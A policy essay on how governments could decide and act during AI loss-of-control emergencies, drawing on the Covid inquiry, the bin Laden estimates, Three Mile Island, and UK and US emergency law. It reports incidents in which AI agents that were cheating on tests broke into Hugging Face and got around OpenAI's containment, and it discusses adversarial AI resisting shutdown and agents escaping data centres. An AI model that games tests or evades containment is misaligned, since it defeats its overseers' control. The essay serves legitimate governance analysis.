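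Hallett called the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". She concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that even earlier restrictions might have shortened it or made it unnecessary. She did not blame the delay on bad science. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports her finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave Downing Street unjustified assurances about his department's ability to cope, which its most senior official failed to correct. Johnson had also been too optimistic about the virus early in the year, and the Institute for Government notes that she criticised him for not chairing COBR on Covid until March. Johnson therefore had to weigh expert advice against reassurances from people he had good reason to think were well informed.

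The inquiry's summary stated that modelling had "established" that an earlier lockdown, on or immediately after 16 March, would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself and took the 48% from a paper by Knock and colleagues and from evidence by Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London.

The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (February 2026) argues that "established" overstated the certainty of a model that depends on many assumptions. It also identifies a mismatch between the claim and the calculation. The summary described bringing forward only the lockdown, but Ferguson confirmed that the model had moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, to about 9 March and 16 March respectively. An earlier lockdown alone would presumably have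 saved fewer lives.

In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive, and pointed out that the main report used more careful language. He stood by the finding on timing because Hallett had reached it from all the evidence and had used the model only as an illustration. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports a harsher criticism from two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who said the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled historical fact. Heneghan was one of the scientists at Johnson's meeting of September 2020, so he was not neutral, but the regulator and the inquiry now largely agree with him about the wording.

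The case for acting a week earlier still holds, because infections were growing so fast that a week was bound to matter. The figure of 23,000 deserves much less trust. The inquiry criticised ministers for treating scenarios as forecasts, but it turned a scenario into a fact when it shortened an 800-page report into a brief summary. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, because each person who shortens a briefing has a good reason to drop a qualification, and the leader usually reads the briefing last.

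### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

Advisers can also give a leader numbers with little filtering. In spring 2011, American intelligence analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama had to decide whether to attack it. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports that estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama later said he found the discussion confusing and even misleading.

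By most accounts, Obama ended the argument over the estimates by calling it a coin flip. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman argued that by settling on 50%, Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the lowest estimates, which were the least credible. The arithmetic supports him. If the only two estimates had been 40% and 95%, an answer of 50% would give the lower one about 82% of the weight. Weighting them equally would give 67.5%.

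Friedman and his co-author, the economist Richard Zeckhauser, think analysts should have given Obama a single average, weighted toward the more credible estimates. They argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed this way. A president who hears "between 40% and 95%" must still act on some particular estimate, and the analysts are better placed than he is to work it out. If a raid was worth its risks only when the chance was above 60%, for example, an estimate of 50% would rule it out and one of 67.5% would justify it.

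Averaging estimates can be wrong when experts have different evidence. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 80%. The average is 80%, but each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds from even to sixteen to one, or about 94%. If both analysts had read the same report, the answer would still be 80%. A leader who hears several experts agree should ask whether they have seen different evidence or are repeating one another.

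Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to state their confidence separately from the probability. In a later article, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), they observe that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence". They separate three things it can mean: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how far new information might move the estimate. The last is the most useful to someone deciding whether to act now. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no further study will change that. There may also be a 50% chance that an agent has escaped a data centre, but if engineers expect to finish checking the outgoing traffic in two hours, that figure could soon move close to 0% or 100%.

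Kay rejects much of this in *The Point Of Probabilities*. He doubts that Obama ever concluded the odds were 50-50, and thinks Obama accepted that he did not know and decided anyway. Kay quotes Obama's complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and little useful information. On this view, a precise number gives a false impression of knowledge about an event that will happen only once.

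Kay may well be right about what Obama was thinking, and his warning applies even more to AI agents, which have far less of a track record than terrorists in hiding. But a leader who refuses to give a number still has to judge whether the chance is high enough to act, as Obama did before sending soldiers into Pakistan. Bin Laden was in the compound, but this doesn't show which estimate was best, since an event with a 40% chance happens quite often.

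### How politicians read evidence

Better briefings would help less if politicians reasoned badly about what they were told. Two experiments with elected politicians suggest that experience in office does little to protect them from ordinary reasoning mistakes.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to several hundred serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as the citizens. They were more inclined than citizens to keep funding a failing policy because money had already been spent on it, and to favor an option when it was presented as the existing policy. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the problem described outcomes as gains or losses. In the standard version of that test,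 people tend to choose the safe option when told how many patients a treatment will save and to gamble when told how many will die, although the numbers are identical.

These results apply to a leader who has publicly backed one expert's explanation of an AI incident and then hears that it was wrong. The leader may order more of the same response because they have already risked their political standing on that explanation.

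In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) studied how beliefs affect politicians' reading of simple data. They asked 954 Danish local politicians to compare two providers of a public service using user satisfaction figures. One provider had clearly done better, so the question had a right answer. Some politicians saw the providers labelled as public and private, so their political views could affect their answers. Depending on the comparison, 84% to 98% of these politicians answered correctly when the right answer suited their views, but only 38% to 61% did when it contradicted them.

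Contrary to their expectations, Baekgaard and colleagues found that politicians' prior attitudes had more influence when the politicians received more evidence, perhaps because a longer list gives a reader more items to seize on. An official who responds to a sceptical minister by adding ten pages to the briefing may therefore make things worse.

Both experiments used short written problems with no real consequences, and participants could not ask an adviser for help. A head of government has staff who can catch a misread table, although they often share the leader's politics. The Danish result still suggests that, as a simple precaution, a minister could look at test results for several AI models before learning which developer made each one, especially if the government has promoted one of those developers.

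### A government's own experts

The officials in RAND's European exercises had to rely on what an AI developer chose to tell them, and wanted technical staff of their own. Britain created AISI in 2023 to test and analyse AI systems without depending on their developers. Its researchers often get models before release. They measure abilities such as hacking and self-copying, and try to break the models' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined.

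In a crisis, AISI could tell a minister whether a model was capable of what people suspected it of doing, whether a developer's reassurance about its safeguards was plausible, and how the model compared with rival companies' models. No single developer can make that comparison as freely, because it lacks the same access to its competitors' unreleased systems. AISI's staff could also explain technical terms to ministers who are too embarrassed to ask a company's engineers.

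Tests are much less useful for finding out what a particular agent is doing now. If a minister had asked AISI on 17 July whether OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, AISI could perhaps have named several models with the necessary skill, but it could not have matched the stolen credentials to the agents' files, because those were on OpenAI's computers. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. A government that runs tests can still be surprised, as AISI's own incident that month showed.

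AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, because it isn't a regulator and they have given it early access to their models voluntarily. A company could withhold an internal model, such as the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal. AISI may also hesitate to embarrass the companies it tests because it needs their goodwill, although publishing its findings gives it some protection.

Developers will always know more about their models than governments do, because they build them, hold the records and can pay engineers far more than a civil service can. But the gap is partly due to access. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI, yet they worked out how many agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face and what many of them were trying to do. The gap is narrower still for open-weight models, because AISI can download the same files and test them without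 permission, and the developer may not know who else is running copies.

A government can also protect the public without knowing more than a company does. In 1960 an American manufacturer asked the Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, knew less about the drug than the manufacturer. She judged the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more until doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide was causing severe birth defects. Kelsey needed enough expertise to recognise weak evidence and the legal power to withhold approval until she got something better.

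AISI has the expertise but lacks the power, and a minister in a fast-moving incident would not have the year that Kelsey had. Governments would need to arrange access to a developer's logs beforehand and have people available who already knew how to read them. Otherwise AISI could only read the developer's summary, and if it agreed, the minister would have a second opinion based on the same evidence as the first.

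## Choosing between drastic action and waiting

Suppose a prime minister's advisers believe an AI agent has entered the computers that run the country's banks and may be spreading. Engineers could stop it by disconnecting the payment networks for several days, but then shops couldn't take cards and employers couldn't pay wages. The advisers think the agent will probably do little harm, though they can't rule out a disaster. The prime minister can order the disconnection now or wait until the engineers know more.

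### A threshold for acting

One way to approach this choice is to compare the cost of acting with the loss that acting would prevent on average. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if the government does nothing, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that action would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when this exceeds *C*. Rearranged, the rule is to act when

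*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose, for illustration, that disconnecting the networks would cost $50 billion, a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, and disconnecting immediately would avert half of that loss. Disconnecting is then justified if the probability of a catastrophe is above 50 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 5%. A prime minister who thought the agent was 90% likely to be harmless should still disconnect the networks.

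| Situation | Cost as the leader counts it | Share of loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting immediately | $50 billion | 0.5 | 5% |
| Acting after a delay | $50 billion | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Acting immediately, but counting the visible cost three times | $150 billion | 0.5 | 15% |
| Both | $150 billion | 0.2 | 37.5% |

Delay raises the threshold for acting because the agent spreads further and disconnection would then avert less of the damage. A prime minister who declines to act when the probability is 4% might find a day later that it has risen to 10% but the threshold is now 12.5%, so the formula still wouldn't justify acting. Leaders who wait for stronger evidence, as British ministers did in March 2020, can therefore miss the period when acting would have done the most good.

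The third row describes a leader who gives extra weight to the harm that voters can see, for political reasons that the next section covers. If the probability of catastrophe were 10%, this leader would leave the networks running, even though the correct threshold for shutting them down was 5%.

The formula assumes that the leader must decide now, so it leaves out the value of learning more. Suppose the probability is 8%, and engineers can run a six-hour test that will show for certain whether the agent can cause a catastrophe. Disconnecting immediately is worth (0.08 × 0.5 × 2,000) − 50, or $30 billion on average. If the prime minister waits for the test, the country pays for a disconnection only in the 8% of cases where it needs one. If disconnecting after the test would still avert 40% of the loss, waiting is worth 0.08 × (0.4 × 2,000 − 50), or $60 billion on average, so the prime minister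 should wait even though 8% is above the threshold.

Waiting is worth slightly less than acting now if the share averted falls to 20% during those six hours. Waiting is also the wrong choice at higher probabilities. At 30%, acting immediately is worth $250 billion, while waiting is worth $225 billion even if the share falls only to 40%. The example also assumes that the test is perfect and finishes on time, which is seldom true of real tests.

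A comparison of expected harm also leaves out whether anyone can undo the decision. If the alarm proves false, a government can reconnect a payment network after a day, which limits the damage, but it can't restore equipment it has destroyed. If two measures have the same expected harm, a leader should therefore be readier to take the reversible one. Waiting can also be irreversible, because if an agent spreads in the meantime, nobody may be able to find all its copies.

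The formula compares one action with inaction, but leaders usually have several options. Suppose that isolating a single bank's computers would cost $2 billion and avert 30% of the loss, which would be worth doing at any probability above about 0.3%. Disconnecting everything would cost another $48 billion and avert another 20% of the loss, or $400 billion, so the extra step is worth taking only above 12%. If an adviser offers only a total shutdown or nothing, the shutdown looks justified at 5%, even though isolating the bank alone would be better at that probability.

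The formula doesn't help a leader who has no idea what *p* is, and adding up dollars hides whose wages and operations the government would be sacrificing. But the formula can show which disagreements matter. If the advisers' estimates of *p* range from 8% to 20%, they all support disconnecting immediately over doing nothing, so the prime minister can ask about the test instead.

### What a government could shut down

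Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the possible measures by how much damage they would do. His framework, published in May, covers only the severe cases that the International AI Safety Report calls loss of control. Containment works by cutting off what an AI system needs to keep operating, such as data centres, networks and electricity. He divides it into three classes:

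| Class | How far containment goes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No further than a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines |
| 1 | Restrictions on parts of the critical infrastructure | Shutting down cloud regions, disrupting networks, disabling robots |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure over a wide area | Cutting off electricity and factories |

Class 2 measures could affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would use them only when humanity is about to lose power permanently, and only with very strong evidence and political approval at the highest level. He concedes in a footnote that such evidence may not arrive quickly. A leader could therefore have to decide whether to use these measures with little time to check that they are necessary.

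How a measure should be triggered depends on the kind of incident it is meant to stop. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems might compete for electricity or money so fast that people can't intervene. Nothing is resisting the operators, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers set up in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings exceed safe limits. If a circuit-breaker fails, he wants the system to disconnect by default, which suits a trading program better than a system that keeps hospital patients alive.

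In an adversarial loss of control, the AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps, with more senior officials authorising each harsher one. He borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate rather than to signal to an opponent. Each measure stays in place until investigators have verified that the danger is over, because reconnecting the networks while a working copy of the AI survives could restart the incident. Leaders therefore can't promise the public an end date when they approve a measure, and the cost in the formula may be several times the cost of the first day.

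Officials would have to know which kind of incident they faced, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been hard to classify, because many were only trying to cheat on a test but they also got around OpenAI's attempts to contain them. OpenAI was wrong to resume the tests within days, as it did in early July, even though nobody had good evidence of an adversary.

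Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of containment when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the containment would do. This matches the formula only when the catastrophe is certain and containment would prevent all of it. If the catastrophe had a 10% probability and containment would avert half the loss, the formula would justify containment only if the threatened loss were at least 20 times the damage containment would do. Leaders who follow Gruetzemacher's rule could also act too late if they count only the damage already done, because no shutdown can prevent that.

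Some proposed countermeasures would use other AI systems to find and remove the one out of control. Gruetzemacher treats these as hypothetical and notes that such a system would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. A leader who approved one might end up with two systems to contain. The electromagnetic weapons that players raised in Robot Insurgency are the most drastic option.

Gruetzemacher claims that leaders will authorise shutdowns more readily if they know society can withstand them, so he wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power. The formula supports part of this claim. If preparations cut the cost of disconnecting the networks from $50 billion to $20 billion, the threshold falls from 5% to 2%, so a leader should act sooner. Gruetzemacher argues that real leaders would do so, but he doesn't measure whether they would. He limits the claim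 to adversarial incidents, because automatic circuit-breakers don't need anyone's permission.

The claim is plausible, and an exercise could test it. Organisers could give the same scenario to several groups of officials, tell half of them that the country has a tested backup payment system, and compare how soon each group disconnects the main system. Resilience may also be politically easier than slowing AI development, as Gruetzemacher says, but he reports that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

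### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a mechanical fault started an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators made it much worse by mistakenly cutting back the emergency cooling. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, found that for the next four days the plant's managers, officials and the public did not understand how serious the accident was. During those days the state's governor, Richard Thornburgh, had to decide whether to evacuate people.

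On the morning of Friday, 30 March, a helicopter measured a high level of radiation above one of the plant's chimneys. Staff at the headquarters of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had just calculated that a serious release could produce the same level on the ground, and they took the reading as confirmation of such a release. They advised the state to evacuate people within 10 miles, but the state's own radiation experts disagreed. People were soon phoning NRC offices to try "to call back that evacuation notice", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*.

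Shortly after ten, Thornburgh phoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who assured him that no evacuation was necessary but suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh advised everyone within 10 miles of the plant to stay inside. The same federal agency had now told him both to move people out and to keep them at home. He asked Hendrie to send him a single expert he could rely on. President Carter phoned about an hour later and agreed to send one.

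When Hendrie called again, Thornburgh asked about pregnant women and small children. Hendrie replied that if his wife were pregnant, he would get his family out, because nobody knew what would happen. Just after half past twelve, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closed the local schools.

The advice was a reasonable compromise. Radiation is more dangerous to small children and during pregnancy, so moving these groups would avert a large share of the possible harm. It would also do far less harm than a general evacuation, which would have moved frail patients out of hospitals and put thousands of cars on the roads at once. The formula compares one drastic measure with doing nothing, so it leaves out less harmful options like the one Thornburgh found.

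Thornburgh's advice to leave covered a few thousand people, but a later telephone survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles, or roughly two in five, had left. Many said the information they were getting was confusing. No buses or shelters were provided for most of them, although they had the weekend to leave. A leader who estimates the disruption a measure will cause from the number of people it officially covers can underestimate it many times over. If a government disconnected one bank, for example, customers of every other bank might start withdrawing their money.

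Harold Denton of the NRC, the expert Carter sent, gave Thornburgh the single source of information he had wanted. This helped the governor, but his office now concentrated on Denton and other federal officials. The Kemeny Commission found that the state practically stopped sending useful information to the counties, and that the director of the state's emergency agency was no longer invited to the governor's briefings. County offices, which would have had to carry out an evacuation, were overwhelmed on Saturday night by calls from people who had heard conflicting reports about a hydrogen bubble.

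A hydrogen bubble had formed at the top of the reactor vessel, and NRC staff feared that oxygen was accumulating in it and that the mixture could explode and break the vessel open. Officials hurriedly planned evacuations out to 10 and 20 miles, although earlier plans had covered only two to five miles. Experts were still arguing about the danger when Carter arrived at the plant on Sunday. Later that day the NRC accepted that its calculations were wrong. Hydrogen dissolved in the cooling water was preventing oxygen from building up, so the bubble could not explode.

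The Kemeny Commission blamed the errors on extreme pressure and on problems the staff had never analysed. If Thornburgh had ordered a full evacuation on Saturday, he would have been acting on a mistake by the country's best-placed experts. But the experts were also too optimistic about the reactor's core. Engineers who examined it years later found that about half of it had melted, much more than anyone had realised in 1979. Little radiation escaped, and the commission judged mental stress to be the accident's main effect on health.

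Thornburgh's restraint therefore turned out well, but partly for reasons he couldn't have known. His better decisions were to ask whom he should believe and to protect the most vulnerable people first. A leader facing an AI agent might find it harder to protect the most vulnerable first. Thornburgh could define the danger area by distance from the plant, but an agent on the internet may be able to reach a hospital in another country as easily as the data centre where it started.

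### Which options are lawful

Pennsylvania law allowed Thornburgh to order an evacuation, but a British minister would have had much less power to make an AI company withdraw a model. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded in a September 2025 report that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The report, which Whittaker summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, also called the companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile".

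CLTR wanted a future AI bill to include emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. CLTR's report made 34 proposals, according to TIME. TIME quoted its author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, warning that ministers might pull levers during a crisis and find them "not really attached to anything". He accepts that dangerous models will be in wide use and concentrates on what the government can do when one causes harm.

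Britain's general emergency law, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting money, energy or communications. The regulations must be necessary, urgent and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. Ministers could probably use this law to disconnect a data centre in Britain. But they have never used it, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the agent would continue to spread while lawyers drafted the regulations. The law also gives ministers no practical way to control a company's servers in California.

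Preparing emergency powers also makes it easier to write a usable plan. Britain's War Book set out what each department would do when war came. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that nobody could have designed or carried out the 1939 version without existing emergency powers and earlier War Books going back to 1911.

In 2026 Parliament debated adding shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems running in them. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported the plan and that the government had not endorsed it. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" as a safeguard against a runaway system, according to ITPro's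 *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*.

The government moved more cautiously. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that officials would develop "robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the announcement included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* covers both the announcement and the criticism).

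A week later the government proposed a new clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* instead presents the amendment as a way to understand how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in regulations. By the time MPs debated the Bill, the Lords had added AI agents to it, and its AI clause let the government gather information when an incident resulted from "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, recounts that the minister could not immediately give an example of an incident the clause would cover. Miller runs AI monitoring at a company that would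 benefit from stricter rules, but the exchange suggests that officials had not settled how to use the power.

The government rejected Clement-Jones's amendment, arguing that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. CLTR's complaint is partly out of date because ministers are gaining a way to demand information, which would have helped in a case like the Australian Medicare breach. But they still have no dedicated power to order an AI company to withdraw a model or shut down a system during an emergency.

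An American president has an easier time reaching the companies, because most leading developers are based in the United States. But US law has no general AI emergency power either, and the existing statutes fit loss-of-control incidents poorly:

- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far this covers the internet.
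- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests, but only against a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad.
- The Defense Production Act helps the government obtain information from industry and put its own orders first. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

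Two of these powers depend on who is responsible for the attack. If China had launched the attack in Robot Insurgency, the president could have claimed a threat of war and had a stronger case for closing networks. If an American company's agent had done the same damage on its own, that justification would be much weaker. The president would then be tempted to blame a foreign state before there was enough evidence. A president who acts without clear authority also risks being overruled in court. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so.

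A president could instead ask a company to stop its agents, and a company facing a national disaster would probably agree. A British prime minister can make the same request but has less influence if the company refuses. Britain may also need Washington's cooperation, because the Trump administration had blocked foreign testing bodies from examining the most advanced models. Britain's AISI had resumed its tests by October 2026.

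China has done more to fit AI into its ordinary emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. With a category and a guide in place, officials would spend less time deciding which plan applied, though they might still respond badly.

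No national law can shut down an agent running in several countries. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can use without waiting for governments to agree. For instance, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. That would help countries share warnings, though each government would still have to order its own data centres to disconnect.

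### The case against broad powers

A power to shut down AI systems could be abused. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate predictions, content or recommendations. This would cover chatbots, spam filters and the software that ranks a newspaper's articles. A minister who could declare an "operational emergency" and close the data centre running these systems would have considerable power over what people could read. Governments in several countries have shut down the internet during protests and elections, usually citing public safety.

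The rest of the Bill raised similar worries. The government tabled 64 amendments, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes's objection that some of them would let ministers force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing. Powers created for one emergency tend to remain available to later ministers, who may define an emergency more loosely.

False alarms are a problem even for a government with good intentions. Suppose that one in every 1,000 suspicious AI incidents would become a catastrophe, and that a detection system flags 99% of the dangerous incidents and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 incidents, it would raise about 11 alarms, of which 10 would be false. Any given alarm would therefore have about a 9% chance of being real.

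With the earlier figures, the 9% chance that an alarm is real is above the 5% threshold, so the government should disconnect the payment networks at every alarm. The 11 shutdowns would cost about $550 billion and prevent an average loss of about $990 billion, but it's hard to imagine a government surviving the second or third false alarm, let alone the tenth. Officials would probably start ignoring the alarms or switch off the detector. This supports Gruetzemacher's view that circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures. They make more sense for an individual company's agents, where a false alarm might waste an afternoon's work.

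Broad powers may also drive companies away. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. A country that gets new models late could be late in using them to find its own security flaws. But the figures don't show how much of the delay regulation caused, and a power that ministers use only in emergencies should deter companies less than rules that apply to every release.

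TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* raises the more practical objection that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. It would be better to know which systems each agent can reach and to revoke its access to them. The article, by an executive at a software company, argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. That is probably right, but a shutdown power is meant to stop incidents that are already under way. OpenAI eventually halted all training and use of the model involved in the Hugging Face attack, and a government might need to order the same if a company refused.

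The government's argument has a similar gap, because it overlooks shutdowns within Britain. Ministers cannot turn off every AI system in the world or recall an open-weight model, but they would not need to if agents in a British data centre were attacking hospitals. They would need to stop only those agents, and they could order the data centre's operator to do so.

The case for narrow powers is therefore stronger. A minister could order an operator to isolate a named system or facility if the operator had failed to contain it. The order could expire after 48 hours unless a judge renewed it, and the minister could be required to publish the reasons once it was safe to do so. This would leave little room to silence a newspaper and would make a false alarm less harmful. The power would be too weak for a Class 2 emergency, for which ministers would still need the Civil Contingencies Act and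 Parliament's approval within a week. It would also work only if the operator could identify the right machines, which took OpenAI several days in July.

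## Rivalry, economic stakes and blame

The formula for when to act counts everyone's losses equally, but real leaders also care whether a rival country will pull ahead, whether markets will fall, and whether voters will blame the government. These pressures usually make leaders wait for stronger evidence of danger, although fear of blame can also make them act too soon.

Rivalry, economic stakes and blame have all been visible in the US government's conduct since July 2026. Most of the public record concerns whether to slow AI development, because President Trump is not known to have faced a decision about shutting down an agent that was spreading. His reasons for refusing a slowdown may not apply in an emergency.

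### Washington after the Hugging Face intrusion

Early in the summer, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for a voluntary safety review, which can give the government up to 30 days of early access. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz call the order full of loopholes. For instance, it exempts open-weight models, including those that Chinese companies release.

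In July, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). More than 1,300 computer scientists later asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in. In September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the speed of development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki doubted that any company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

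On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns that AI might lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, and then spoke about the danger of losing to China. Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington to the warnings.

Later that month Trump hosted China's leader, Xi Jinping. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

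On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and that he ordered federal agencies that day to adopt it. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities with internal teams, hire outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. The accord is voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as encouraging "self-policing".

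On 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes Clayton as a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The force's main task is to keep the United States in the lead in AI, but its charter also covers incidents. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it will review how the government learns of breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Its report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

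The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In early December the Super Intelligence Force met the AI companies, which had until the end of the year to set up their internal teams and hire auditors. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the oversight committee was to meet by 31 January.

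None of these steps gave the president a new power to stop an AI system. If an agent had begun spreading through American networks in early December, he would have had to rely on the same poorly suited statutes as in July.

### Trump's reasons, and the motives others see

Trump mostly explains his position by citing competition with China. On 10 September he said the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win at AI, and that it was ahead of China "by a pretty good period". AFP reports that he has also argued that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. Clayton made the argument about competition more fully when he took the job. He said "the risk of not being first is high" because adversaries would create new dangers, while being first would help the country deal with the risks of AI in general.

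Others see additional motives. AP reports that Trump views the industry as an engine of the stock market. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives phoned the president to complain about possible new policies, which officials then changed or dropped. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns.

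This is evidence that the industry had access and influence, but it doesn't prove what motivated Trump. Garcia left before the Hugging Face intrusion, and donors often support politicians who already agree with them. A president would refuse to slow the industry down whether he sincerely feared China or wanted share prices to rise, so Trump's motive can't be inferred from his refusal.

His treatment of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is a slightly better test, because the two motives conflict there. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. This limits an American company's market to hold China back, which suggests that the rivalry is more than an excuse. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days earlier in a scandal over a suspected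 Chinese spy, and Lau and colleagues report that he got his job back after Trump lobbied the board directly. Other officials may also have been more responsible than Trump for the chip restrictions, since The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* links them to divisions within his administration.

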